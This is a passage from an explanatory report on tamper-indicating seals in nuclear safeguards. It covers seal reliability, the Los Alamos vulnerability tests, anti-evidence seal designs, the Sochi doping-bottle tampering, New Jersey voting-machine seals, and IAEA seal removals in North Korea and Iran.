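Data links fail too, and a missing message is hard to interpret because the host may be jamming the radio or a technician may have unplugged equipment by mistake. Sandia's wireless system stores messages in both the seal and the translator, with enough room for several years. Each seal also reports on its condition regularly, typically twice a day, so inspectors soon notice if it stops. When the link returns, they can retrieve everything they missed, unless somebody has destroyed the seal in the meantime.

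### How often do they fail?

The best published figure for field reliability comes from the IAEA, which reported more than 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. The agency defines availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses, so 99.9% would mean one failure per thousand uses. But the figure combines electronic seals with cameras, radiation instruments and unattended monitoring systems, so it doesn't show how often the seals fail. It also measures whether equipment worked, not whether it missed tampering or gave false alarms.

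Manufacturers and the IAEA test equipment before inspectors use it. *The Environmental Qualification of the VACOSS-S Seal* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1989) reports on such testing for VACOSS. Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004) describe how EOSS was tested for temperature, humidity, vibration, shock, drops and electromagnetic interference. Such tests can show that a seal should survive ordinary conditions, but they don't measure how often seals fail over years in a working plant. There appear to be no published field rates of false alarms for VACOSS, EOSS or the RMSA.

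This is a serious omission, because a seal that checks its loop eight times a second makes about 250 million checks a year. If the detector missed one pulse in a hundred million and the seal logged every missed pulse as an opening, each seal would produce two or three false alarms a year. Requiring several missed pulses in a row would eliminate most of these false alarms, but it would also lengthen the gap an intruder could exploit.

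Even rare false alarms add up when many seals are in use. If 2,000 active seals each gave one false alarm every ten years, inspectors would have about 200 a year to investigate, or nearly four a week. If every alarm needed a visit, that would add about 7% to the roughly 3,000 field verifications that the IAEA carried out in 2025.

### When nobody can answer an alert

The IAEA has used remote monitoring routinely since 1997. By 2010 it had connected 140 camera systems and 93 radiation monitors to its headquarters in Vienna, and it estimated that each connection cost about as much per month to run as home internet. Remote reading also spares inspectors some trips to the tops of tall casks and into high-radiation areas. Getting an inspector to the site in time is much harder than getting a message to Vienna.

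Schoeneman gives the example of a fiber seal in a store of weapons-usable material. If the fiber breaks, the seal sends an alert and a security team responds immediately. This works well when a state is guarding its own material, but under a treaty the guards work for the host state, which is the suspected cheater. Suppose the host needs two hours to empty a container, the alert arrives within a minute, and an inspector arrives three days later. The alert doesn't prevent the removal, but it gives inspectors the date of the break and cuts the time the host has to put everything back, perhaps from months to three days.

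Inspectors can follow up an alert on site only if they have a right to visit at short notice and the host honors it. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its governing board that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. If an electronic seal there had reported an open loop in March, the agency could have demanded an explanation but could not have visited to check whether the material was still there.

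Remote data can still be valuable when inspectors lack access, as long as it shows no problem. The IAEA says its remote data collection, unattended monitoring, and containment and surveillance systems played a vital role in maintaining continuity of knowledge at facilities that its inspectors had difficulty reaching, particularly in Ukraine. Regular authenticated reports that a loop has stayed closed can support that continuity for months. If a report shows that the loop has opened, inspectors may have to go and measure the contents again.

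## How easily have seals been defeated in tests?

The best-known tests of seals come from Los Alamos National Laboratory's Vulnerability Assessment Team, which the physicist Roger Johnston led from 1992. In a vulnerability assessment, testers look for ways to defeat a seal and for countermeasures. By 2006 the team had assessed 244 designs in detail and had defeated every one, more than half of them in under a minute. After moving to Argonne National Laboratory, Johnston and Warner presented the same totals in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*.

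### One person with simple tools

The number of seal designs tested grew over about a decade. In 1995 *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covered 79. Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, covered 94, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables and only three electronic seals. They demonstrated 132 defeats, which took from three seconds to just over two hours. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported 289 defeats of 198 designs, and by 2006 the team had demonstrated 393 defeats of 244 designs. About half of the 244 were in use for critical purposes. According to Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, 46 of the 244, or 19%, had a role in nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world.

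The published attack times are for a well-practised person working alone, with tools and supplies that almost anyone could buy. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) lists an artist, a former car body repairman and an industrial psychologist among the team's members, along with physicists, technicians and students. The team could use a national laboratory's equipment, but Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006) reported in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* that they had not yet seen a seal that required a high-tech attack.

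These are the figures for the fastest attack on each of the 244 designs:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Attack time | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few seals were much harder to defeat than the rest. One person could defeat most of the designs within about two minutes and all of them within about 30. A note in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) defines attack time as the time spent at the container. This excludes preparation elsewhere, such as making a counterfeit in a workshop, and practice, which often took much longer than thinking of the attack.

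Even so, a really good attacker would probably need less time than these tests suggest. In 2005 Johnston gave a mean of 2.7 minutes for 213 designs, or about 575 minutes in total. A year later the mean was 1.4 minutes for 244 designs, or about 340 minutes in total. Adding 31 seals can't reduce the total, so the team had either found faster attacks on seals it had already defeated or changed which attacks it counted. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge that testers never know whether they have found the best attack.

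### Why a higher price buys so little

Expensive seals took hardly longer to defeat than cheap ones. Across the 393 attacks, attack time had a linear correlation of 0.10 with a seal's price and 0.19 with its level of technology. Price therefore accounted for 1% of the variation in attack time, and technology for less than 4%. Each extra dollar per seal added about 0.3 seconds on average, so delaying an attacker by one minute would cost roughly $200 more per seal.

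A straight line is a crude way to summarize prices that differ by a factor of 10,000, because the few most expensive seals largely determine its slope. If attack time rose a little with each tenfold increase in price, the line could understate the connection. The method also measures only how quickly a seal can be defeated. An expensive seal could take 43 seconds, like a cheap one, and still be more likely to show an inspector that something was wrong.

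Johnston says electronic seals did no better because they have more parts to attack and because inspectors trust the readers too much, accepting a seal that the reader passes even when it has obvious physical damage.

### Ten classes of attack

The team identified at least 105 types of attack on seals. Johnston sorts most of them into ten classes:

- **Picking:** opening the seal without leaving damage.
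- **Unsealing:** opening it and then repairing or hiding the damage.
- **Backdoors:** putting a defect into the seal before anyone uses it.
- **Data tampering:** altering serial numbers, records or inspection reports.
- **Reader attacks:** interfering with the device that checks the seal, or imitating it.
- **Electronic attacks:** interfering with sensors, power, signals or stored data.
- **Replication:** getting a duplicate from the factory that makes the seals.
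- **Counterfeiting:** making a copy somewhere else.
- **Failure-mode attacks:** provoking a mistake in the sealing program, or waiting for one.
- **Sabotaged sealing:** having the wrong seal applied, or a door left open behind it.

Most of these attacks involve the factory, the storeroom, the reader, the records or the people, not just the seal on the door, so a tougher seal body would do little to stop them. Even counterfeiting often relies on deceiving people, since a copy usually only has to look right and appear to work.

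Some classes are also easier for a treaty host than for a thief. In *Nuclear safeguards and security* (2005), Johnston, Warner and colleagues warned that few seals are designed for situations where the person attaching them, such as a host's employee, may have a hidden agenda.

### How did the testers know that nobody would notice?

A seal is defeated only if the inspector misses the tampering, so everything depends on how the team established that. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) gives a breakdown of the evidence for the 393 attacks:

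| Basis for calling the attack a defeat | Share of attacks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous blind or double-blind test with actual users or inspectors | 7% | 28 |
| Less formal test in which they examined attacked seals | 7% | 28 |
| Users or inspectors saw a demonstration and agreed it would work | 22% | 86 |
| Users heard a briefing and agreed | 30% | 118 |
| The testers' own judgment | 34% | 134 |

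In a blind test, the inspectors don't know which seals the testers have attacked, and in a double-blind test, neither do the people running the session. In the table, only about 55 of the 393 attacks passed either kind of test, formal or informal. For the other 86%, the claim that inspectors would miss the tampering is an opinion.

The view that these attacks would work is an informed opinion, and the users who agreed with it had some reason not to. Johnston describes security managers who reacted to bad news about their seals with hysteria or denial, so a user's admission that an attack would work is some evidence that it would. But watching a skilled person reseal a box is very different from picking out that box a month later from a row of fifty, and people could reasonably overestimate or underestimate how well they would do.

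Sponsors limited the team's choice of evidence. They were rarely willing to pay for thorough blind tests and were usually content with a description or a demonstration. Johnston also argues that extreme realism is probably unnecessary when an attack is simple, quick and cheap. Those qualities are good evidence that many people could carry out the attack, but weaker evidence that an inspector would miss it, because a quick, cheap attack may also be sloppy.

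Where the team did run tests, the conditions probably favored the inspectors. Security managers often sent their best people, who knew that they were being tested and were unusually alert. An attack that passed under those conditions should do at least as well on an ordinary working day. (In a separate test on food and drug packaging, experts in tamper detection did no better than guessing.)

The totals, including the count of 244 defeated designs, also don't give the probability of detecting an attack on a particular seal, which an inspector needs to judge how much to trust an intact one. Los Alamos counted a seal as defeated when an attack "reliably fooled" the inspection procedure, but it doesn't say whether that meant 19 times out of 20 or less often, or how many attacks failed their tests. Johnston and Garcia describe defeat as a matter of degree and probability, because inspectors may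 miss a crude attack or catch a subtle one.

### Which inspection did the attacks get past?

If the team had a particular use of a seal in mind, it tested the attack against the inspection procedure used there. Otherwise it followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure or, if there wasn't one, devised a procedure it considered typical. In some tests, the team therefore defeated a seal under its own idea of an inspection procedure rather than one in actual use.

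The difference matters a lot for the IAEA's metal cup seal, which staff in Vienna take apart. Johnston and Garcia describe a scheme that grades defeats by how close an examination they survive:

1. A type 1 defeat survives the usual or recommended inspection.
2. A type 2 defeat survives an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal.
3. A type 3 defeat survives a careful look at the inside and outside after the inspector opens the seal.
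4. A type 4 defeat survives state-of-the-art forensic analysis.

Someone who defeats a metal cup seal has to get past something like the type 3 examination, because a microscope in Vienna may reveal a repair that looks fine on the cask. The team put about 15% of its 289 defeats, or roughly 43, in type 4 because it could not identify any method or technology that would reveal them. This is less convincing than if a forensic laboratory had examined the seals and failed to detect the defeats. Johnston and Garcia concede that nobody can prove that no such technology exists.

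By the same reasoning, the team thought some form of examination could reveal about 85% of its defeats, but inspectors might not carry out that examination on thousands of seals a year.

### From a test bench to a treaty

Attack time, the figure people quote most often from these studies, is probably the least relevant one for treaties. It matters to a thief who has a few minutes with a parked truck, but a host may have months alone with a seal. A seal that takes 30 minutes to defeat is then hardly better than one that takes 43 seconds, unless a camera monitors it. If a camera takes a picture every ten minutes, a 43-second attack at a random moment has about a 7% chance of being photographed, whereas a 30-minute attack would appear in about three pictures. The host would also need time to open the container and do something with the contents.

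Tests of a seal on its own call for caution, partly because a host that defeats the seal perfectly may still be caught by a camera or a new measurement of the contents. Johnston and Garcia point out that users rarely rely on a seal alone, and that its interactions with guards, fences and alarms are extraordinarily hard to analyze. Johnston preferred to assess seals for a specific user and use protocol but sometimes had to study them in isolation.

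In other ways the tests were easier on the seals than an attack by a state would be. One person with $78 worth of tools has far fewer resources than a government. The testers also needed dozens or even hundreds of samples to do a good job, but clients often gave them exactly one and wanted it back undamaged, a limit that a host would not face. Surviving these tests would therefore have been little evidence that a seal could resist a state. No seal survived, and a state could defeat them too, since it can do anything that one practised person can do.

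Los Alamos published totals and withheld the details of individual attacks, which was sensible because those details would also help cheaters. But the published summaries also leave out which 46 designs had a nuclear role, separate attack times for those designs, and how the team decided that inspectors would miss the tampering. It is therefore unclear how many of the 46, if any, failed blind tests.

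The figure of 46 is a little uncertain. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues referred to at least 20 seals then in nuclear use, while an article by Johnston from the same year gave at least 35 in use or under serious consideration. So some of the 46 may only have been under consideration at the time. "Nuclear safeguards" can also mean a state guarding its own material, so the 46 are not all treaty seals. The IAEA may know much more than the public, since Los Alamos names it as one of the team's clients.

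### Has anyone else got the same result?

The closest thing to an outside replication comes from a lawsuit over voting machines in New Jersey, in which Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, was an expert witness. For the November 2008 election, the state added tape, a wire seal and a screw cap seal to the plastic strap already on each machine. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* reports that all of these were types Johnston and Garcia had found easy to defeat. In it, Appel recalls that he had read about weak seals but had never tried to defeat one.

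Appel found that he could easily defeat the state's seals, and told the court how. In January 2009 the state said it was replacing them. Appel took samples of the new seals to his basement and within a day or two had worked out how to defeat them all, as he recounts on the blog Freedom to Tinker. The abstract of his later journal article, reproduced in Schneier's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011), concludes that seals are usually easy to defeat, given the way they are typically made and used.

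This is good evidence that an intelligent beginner can defeat commercial seals. It is weaker evidence about treaty seals, which may have identifying marks hidden inside them and trained staff to examine them. Computerwoche's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti tamper devices* describes a demonstration that adds little independent evidence, because one of the two demonstrators, Michaud, had worked with the Argonne team. However, Michaud said that the same types of device are also used on containers for nuclear equipment and waste. Schwettmann, the other demonstrator, said that people who look and test specifically for tampering can find it, but that in most cases a seal gets only a quick glance. No outside group appears to have published a comparable test of the IAEA's own seals.

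### Do the results apply to newer seals?

The 244 designs all date from 2006 or earlier, so they don't include the IAEA's Field Verifiable Passive Seal or its newest active seal. Testers defeated all 46 of the designs with a nuclear role, which implies, with 95% confidence, that they could defeat at least 94% of similar designs. That estimate may not apply to the new seals, which aren't a random sample of such designs. The new passive seal, for instance, comes with a reader that compares photographs, so inspecting it depends less on someone's memory of how it looked. The old results are a strong reason to distrust a new seal until skilled testers have attacked it, but they can't show whether those testers would defeat it.

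The IAEA describes its new passive seal as "more secure" than the old one but does not mention Johnston's findings. However, DSIAC, a US defense information center, reports that the agency is concerned that someone could bypass and repair its devices or counterfeit them, which is why Sandia's engineers developed a seal that darkens when opened. Neither the agency nor any seal manufacturer seems to have published a direct reply to the Los Alamos figures. Johnston says manufacturers are reluctant even to publicize countermeasures, because this draws attention to their products' weaknesses and might hurt sales.

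Johnston has not become more optimistic about the field as a whole. In a letter in Physics Today's *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific viable solutions*, he calls counterfeiting and tamper detection "largely unsolved problems".

### Cheap fixes that few people make

Johnston's team found simple and inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of its attacks and feasible but harder ones for another 27%. The other 13%, about 50 attacks, had no practical countermeasure. Johnston doesn't conclude that inspectors should give up seals. Most of the fixes change how people install and inspect the seal rather than its hardware. For example, most inspectors would need to be given a genuine seal to compare with the one in front of them, and many companies would have to stop disposing of used seals so carelessly that an attacker can collect parts for counterfeits.

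These changes are "almost never implemented", according to the abstract of *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002). Johnston and Garcia write that a distressed manager tends to ask whether there is a simple countermeasure, relax on hearing that there is, and never adopt it. A countermeasure can also create new weaknesses, so the team recommends another assessment after any change, but clients rarely pay for one.

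### Erasing a secret instead of storing an alarm

Johnston also thinks ordinary seals have a basic design flaw. Opening one leaves evidence, such as a torn film, a scratched case or an entry in memory, and that evidence has to survive until the inspector returns. In the meantime, the host can hide the damage, erase the entry or replace the seal with a clean copy.

An anti-evidence seal reverses this by holding a secret, from the time the inspector installs it, that proves nobody has opened it yet. Opening the seal destroys the secret. The host has no damage to repair, and a perfect copy of the hardware is useless without the secret. Johnston considers the Cobra seal an early, related design because cutting its fibers disrupts the pattern that identifies it. But anyone with access to a Cobra seal can study its pattern, and the team found that seals of this general kind were often easier to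 counterfeit than one might assume.

The criticism applies best to mechanical seals and simple electronic ones, and less well to EOSS, which already authenticates its log and erases its keys if someone opens the housing. Johnston objects that authentication isn't secure when an adversary can get physical access to the device, because the adversary may be able to read the key. That is a fair concern, but it also applies to an anti-evidence seal, which sits in the same building and keeps its own secret in memory. The main difference is that an anti-evidence seal erases its secret as soon as it detects that the container is open, whereas EOSS has to keep its key after someone opens the loop so that it can authenticate later entries.

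### The Time Trap

The Time Trap is an electronic anti-evidence seal that the team built from $8 worth of parts. It usually sits inside the container, and it works like this:

1. The inspector presses a start button. The seal uses the exact microsecond of the press to generate a random key between 1 and 65,535, and displays it for the inspector to write down.
2. The inspector puts the seal in the container and closes it before a countdown ends. The seal measures the light level, its battery voltage and the temperature, so that it can detect later changes.
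3. Every minute, the seal combines the key with the current time to compute a new two-letter code. It does this with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to carry out but hard to reverse. The display stays blank.
4. When the seal detects that somebody has opened the container, it erases the key within microseconds and part of the hash function within milliseconds. The display then permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute.
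5. The inspector checks that the displayed time is the present time and uses the written key to check the code.

The seal can reveal that a container was opened without identifying who opened it. Suppose the host opens it at 02:15 on March 9, and the display freezes at that time with the code RF. When the inspector arrives at 10:00 on June 1, the display should show the current time and the code for that minute, perhaps KM. The host could build a copy that shows the right time, but it can't compute the right code because the seal erased the key when the container was opened in March.

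A host could guess the two-letter code. Each letter comes from a set of 13, chosen to look and sound distinct, so there are 169 possible codes and a random guess has a 0.59% chance of being right. A host that knew the hash function, as a treaty host might well, could raise its chance to roughly 2%, because only about 390 of the possible keys would have produced RF at 02:15. A longer key and a longer code would make both kinds of guess hopeless, with almost no drawback.

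The inspector can report the displayed time and code to headquarters over an ordinary phone line. Someone who altered the message could cause a false alarm but could not hide that a seal had been opened. If headquarters keeps the key to itself, a correct report also shows that the inspector looked at the seal. The code also helps when the host's staff have to attach or remove the seals, because a substitute seal would not hold the right secret.

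The team made other versions that reveal their secret only to someone with the right password. One, for trucks, speaks a secret slogan chosen from 135 possibilities, and the inspector can check it without opening the door. That would suit IAEA storage better than the Time Trap, which an inspector can check only by opening the container.

### Problems that the inventors concede

The Time Trap can only report an entry that its sensors detect. If somebody gets in without triggering them, the key survives and the seal later shows the inspector the correct code. Johnston and Warner list "sneaking past the sensors" as a problem, along with choosing which sensors to use and how many. The basic version has a light sensor, which works well only in a nearly light-tight container. The prototype can take up to 14 more sensors, including ones for magnetic fields, tilt and movement, but each adds cost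 and another possible source of false alarms. The inventors also list false alarm rates as an open question.

Batteries cause more trouble because, as Johnston and colleagues concede, no electronic seal can reliably distinguish battery failure from tampering. The Time Trap erases its key if the voltage falls too low, since some attacks on electronic seals involve the power supply. An inspector who found a dead Time Trap after 18 months would have to treat the container as possibly opened, and a host that had opened it could claim that the battery had failed.

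Somebody also has to manage the keys. The inventors had cargo in mind, where a key has to stay secret only for the length of a trip. Under a treaty, it might have to stay secret for years, and the host's escort could be standing next to the display when the key is first shown. Loading the key electronically beforehand would avoid showing it, but the agency would then have to protect the loading device.

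Long intervals also make the clock less useful. Johnston's design needs a clock accurate to a few seconds a day, and under the instructions the inspector accepts a time that is correct to within about a minute. A clock that gained three seconds a day would be a minute wrong after 20 days and about 18 minutes wrong after a year. Johnston proposes that inspectors guard the container for as long as the likely error before they open it. That takes less than a minute for most shipments, but it could be tedious to repeat for each of 200 casks.

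Johnston and Warner also admit that anti-evidence seals require more work than most users do now, that their prototypes may not be the best way to apply the idea, and that almost nobody is interested in better seals. The team had devised more than 20 new designs by 2006 but had money to develop only four beyond a proof of principle. It rated the Time Trap's security as high but called its ratings "only speculation", because none of the seals was fully developed and a seal's vulnerabilities depend on its exact details. No outside team seems to have published an attempt to defeat an anti-evidence seal.

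## Have seals been defeated outside the laboratory?

People have certainly defeated seals in the field, but nobody knows how often. In a laboratory test, the testers know which seals they attacked and can count the ones that inspectors missed. In the field, if a host removes a seal openly, everyone soon knows. If it defeats the seal secretly, investigators may find out later, perhaps years after the seal passed inspection, or they may never find out and so can't count the case.

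The known cases therefore understate the total and give a misleading picture of tampering. Someone who has mostly heard about cut wires may expect every attack to leave a cut wire. *Summary of Common Security Mistakes* (Johnston and Warner, 2011) lists as a mistake the assumption that a seal will be visibly torn if someone has tampered with it.

### Sample bottles at the Sochi Olympics

The best-documented covert defeat of seals by a state involved the bottles that hold urine samples in doping control. Officials divide an athlete's sample between an A bottle and a B bottle. The laboratory tests the A bottle first, and if it finds something suspicious, the athlete can ask for a test of the B bottle. The second test is a useful check only if nobody has opened the B bottle in the meantime.

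The bottles at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russia, came from the Swiss company Berlinger. In a statement on the Citizens Commission website, the company said that neither its own staff nor an independent institute had managed to open a sealed bottle, including the Sochi model. It added that its specialists could always tell whether somebody had tampered with one.

In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, a former director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, alleged in The New York Times that Russian athletes' samples had been swapped as part of a scheme. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate. His *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) traces the effort to open the sample bottles back to September 2012, when WADA asked the Moscow laboratory for 67 pairs of samples. The laboratory tampered with the A samples of ten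 athletes but could not open their B bottles. By February 2013 Russia's security service, the FSB, could take the caps off and put them back. The FSB tested the technique at a student sports event in July 2013 and used it at the Sochi Winter Olympics the following February. The Moscow laboratory then swapped samples monthly for the rest of 2014.

The Los Alamos testers typically needed minutes to devise an attack on a seal. The FSB seems to have needed up to five months, so the bottle may have been much harder to defeat than most of the 244 designs tested at Los Alamos. But a treaty host may have the same type of seal in its buildings for decades, which would give it far longer than five months to devise an attack.

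Russia also controlled the building, as a host country would under a treaty. Staff at the Sochi laboratory waited until the last foreign workers had left for the night, then passed the bottles out of the secure area through what McLaren calls a "mouse hole". An FSB officer took the B bottles away and brought them back open, and the staff replaced the urine with clean urine, usually from the same athlete. By morning the bottles were back in a secure room and looked untouched.

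Rodchenkov's disclosures, not routine checks, exposed the scheme more than three years after the FSB first opened a B bottle.

### Marks inside the caps

McLaren hired an expert in firearms and tool marks, who opened and reclosed unused bottles of the Sochi type. An untrained person could see nothing wrong, but scratches inside the caps were visible under a microscope. The expert then found similar marks on stored bottles from the Games. On Johnston and Garcia's scale, the method looks like a type 2 defeat, since only an examination of the inside revealed it.

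The number of bottles the FSB opened is less clear. McLaren reports marks on all 96 B bottles that the expert examined from "protected" Olympic athletes, whose samples the laboratory was supposed to swap. But in the summary of the same report, McLaren gives the number of bottles as 44. McLaren's team also tested 96 samples for salt, so somebody may have confused the two counts. For the Paralympics, McLaren reports marks on all 21 bottles in one passage and on only 18 in another, because leaked sediment hid the inside of the other three caps.

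McLaren's team also examined a later batch of 26 samples from a list of those that Rodchenkov knew in December 2014 were incriminating. It found marks on 25 of the B bottles. The unmarked bottle provided an accidental comparison, because the scheme had not required anyone to open it.

The team also tested the urine itself, as a nuclear inspector might remeasure the contents of a suspect cask. Six samples from Sochi contained more salt than a healthy person's urine can, and two contained too little. Rodchenkov had said staff added salt or water to make the clean urine match the measurements on the athlete's form. Two female ice hockey players' samples contained male DNA. But the salt test identified only 8 of 96 samples, and DNA tests could not reveal a swap when the replacement came from the same athlete. So checking the contents isn't always a good substitute for checking the seal, especially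 if the host has had time to prepare a convincing replacement.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) wanted a second opinion before punishing anyone. Denis Oswald, who headed its commission on the athletes' cases, explained in Around the Rings' *New Tests for Sochi Olympic Samples* (2021) that it had asked forensic scientists in Lausanne to examine the bottles "to be on the safe side". They used a different method and included blind samples. Champod (2017), in *Summary of the methodology development and the results obtained*, gives these results for 127 bottles from Sochi:

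| Marks associated with tampering | Bottles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple marks | 25 | 20% |
| Isolated marks | 18 | 14% |
| None | 84 | 66% |

These shares are much lower than McLaren's, but that doesn't necessarily mean the experts disagreed. McLaren's team concentrated on athletes it already suspected, whereas the IOC examined all the available urine samples from Russian athletes at the Games, according to its page *Sochi 2014 re-analysis and investigations*. How much the experts must have disagreed depends on which of McLaren's totals is right. If he had 96 marked bottles and all were among the 127, they must have disagreed about at least 53, because Lausanne found marks of any kind on only 43. If he had only 44, they may have disagreed about as few as one.

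Champod also estimated how tightly 15 of the bottles with multiple marks had been closed before anyone tampered with them. None had been fully closed, so a weakness in the procedure for using the bottles may have made tampering easier, regardless of the bottles' quality.

### From an opened bottle to a guilty athlete

By late 2017 the IOC had opened cases against 46 athletes. Many of those it punished appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which decided 39 appeals together and found the evidence insufficient in 28 of them (CAS, 2018).

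One of the 28 was the cross-country skier Alexander Legkov, whose bottles had multiple marks. FasterSkier quotes the panel's view that proof that a bottle had been opened would be "considerable, albeit not conclusive" evidence that someone had substituted the urine. The panel also criticized the expert's testimony about the marks. It accepted that normal use did not produce them, but did not accept that this proved how they were made.

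Even proof that somebody had opened the bottle would not have shown that Legkov knew about it. An arms inspector has an easier task here, because the host is responsible for the sealed item whoever opened it, and the inspector only has to decide whether the contents can still be trusted. But a host accused of cheating could still argue, as Legkov did, that the marks might have an innocent cause. To answer that, inspectors would need to know what ordinary handling does to a seal, preferably from tests they did before the dispute.

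### Trouble with the redesigned bottle

Berlinger introduced a new bottle, the BEREG-KIT Geneva, in September 2017. Within about four months, WADA advised against using it at the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang. WADA (2018) confirmed that people could open some of the new bottles by hand without leaving evidence of tampering, whether or not the bottles had been frozen. It recommended returning to a 2016 model. Associated Press (2018) reported that Sweden's anti-doping agency said it would stop using the new bottles.

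This was arguably a worse failure than the one at Sochi. Investigators could still find marks inside the Sochi caps years later, but they may find nothing on a bottle that opens without leaving evidence. The flaw also affected only some of the bottles, so a buyer who tested a handful could easily have missed it. If one bottle in ten were faulty, for example, a sample of five would have a 59% chance of including no faulty ones.

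In March 2018 Berlinger told WADA that a customer had found bottles cracking when frozen. Most were the Geneva model, which the company had already stopped making, but a few came from the latest batch of the older design. WADA later said that Berlinger had decided to leave the doping-control business immediately. Sports officials had a replacement available in January, but its manufacturer was about to stop supplying it. An inspection agency that depends on a single seal design could face the same problem.

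### New Jersey's voting machines

The procedure for using seals on New Jersey voting machines would probably have missed an attack, although none is known from the lawsuit in which Andrew Appel testified. In 2004 Appel watched poll workers close a polling place and noticed plastic strap seals on the cartridges that stored the votes. The workers were supposed to write each seal's serial number on an official report. Appel's colleague Ed Felten later obtained dozens of these reports, and about half had no number, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*.

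To detect a swapped seal, officials need to compare the number recorded when the seal was attached with the number recorded when it was removed. If workers forgot to record the number half the time at attachment and, independently, half the time at removal, officials could compare the numbers for only a quarter of the seals. An attacker could then swap seals without copying the number and would usually go undetected.

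The seals were also in the wrong place. A court order gave Appel and several other computer scientists a month with the machines' hardware and source code. *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine* (Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2009) describes the machines as vulnerable to a wide variety of attacks. Appel had told the court in September 2008 that the program that counted the votes was easy to replace. Freedom to Tinker's *Security Seals on AVC Advantage Voting Machines are Easily Defeated* recounts that no seal stopped anyone from removing the cover over the circuit board. An intact strap on the cartridge was therefore no evidence that the software was unaltered.

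Princeton CITP reports that when a judge asked New Jersey how it planned to secure its voting machines, the state proposed more seals a few weeks later. Appel defeated those seals and then their replacements. Each time, the state changed the seals after they were successfully challenged, although much of the problem lay in how people used them.

There is some evidence that the state did not carry out its later promises either. Boing Boing (2011) quoted Appel's conclusion that New Jersey had not effectively implemented security measures ordered by the court. Appel was writing about a disputed election in which he thought software fraud probably had not occurred. No one seems to have shown that an attacker ever defeated the seals to change a result in New Jersey. But because so many numbers are missing, the absence of a known attack is weak evidence that there was none.

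### Seals that states removed openly

In the best-known cases involving IAEA seals, removing them took no skill. In December 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, where the sealed material included about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing plutonium. It expelled the inspectors by the end of the month, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

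The agency knew at once that the seals were gone, but it could not act on the warning. Governments had years to respond before the first test, which is more notice than a covert diversion might have given them.

In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals at its Natanz enrichment site and two related locations so that it could restart enrichment research. Inspectors watched the removal, stayed in the country and could keep monitoring the equipment. Openly breaking a seal does limited damage to continuity of knowledge if an inspector is present and can attach another or watch what happens next. In North Korea the agency lost its seals, cameras and inspectors within days. Iran also restricted inspectors, but more gradually, and in February 2006 it stopped applying an agreement that gave them broader access.

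These cases also show why a state might not bother with covert methods. A state willing to accept the political consequences can cut the wire, which is quicker and more reliable than forging a seal. Covert defeat makes more sense for a state that wants to keep the benefits of appearing to comply.

### Iran since June 2025

The present dispute in Iran differs from these cases because the IAEA does not know whether its seals are intact. The agency says its inspectors last verified the uranium enriched to 60% a few days before Israel began its attacks on June 13, 2025. According to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), they had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg. The other 8 kg is an estimate for material they had not yet checked.

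The agency believes roughly 200 kg of this uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan. A satellite image from June 9, 2025, shows a truck with 18 blue containers entering a tunnel there, and analysts think the containers held highly enriched uranium. But Rafael Grossi told the Associated Press in *UN nuclear chief* (2026) that inspectors had been unable to confirm whether the material and the agency's seals were still there. Satellite images had also shown regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, which the agency raised with Iran in February, but inspectors can't use such images to check seals underground.

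By November 2026, inspectors had returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June and mid-September, but Iran had still not let them into any of the sites bombed in 2025. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

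Seventeen months without a visit would weaken the evidence from even an intact seal. Iran has had plenty of time to study the seals, and the agency cannot use recent camera footage to check what happened around them. If inspectors return, they will probably need to measure the uranium regardless of the seals' condition. Intact seals could still support those measurements and help inspectors decide where to start.

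Seals can't help with a plant that inspectors have never entered, because an inspector has to establish what is inside before a seal can preserve that knowledge. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing started. In Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency acknowledges that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

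### Has a state secretly defeated an IAEA seal?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) seal being defeated outside the laboratory. This is mildly reassuring, because the agency has verified tens of thousands of seals a year. Its staff also open metal cup seals in Vienna and examine the inside, and the same kind of inspection exposed the tampering with urine sample bottles at the Sochi Olympics.

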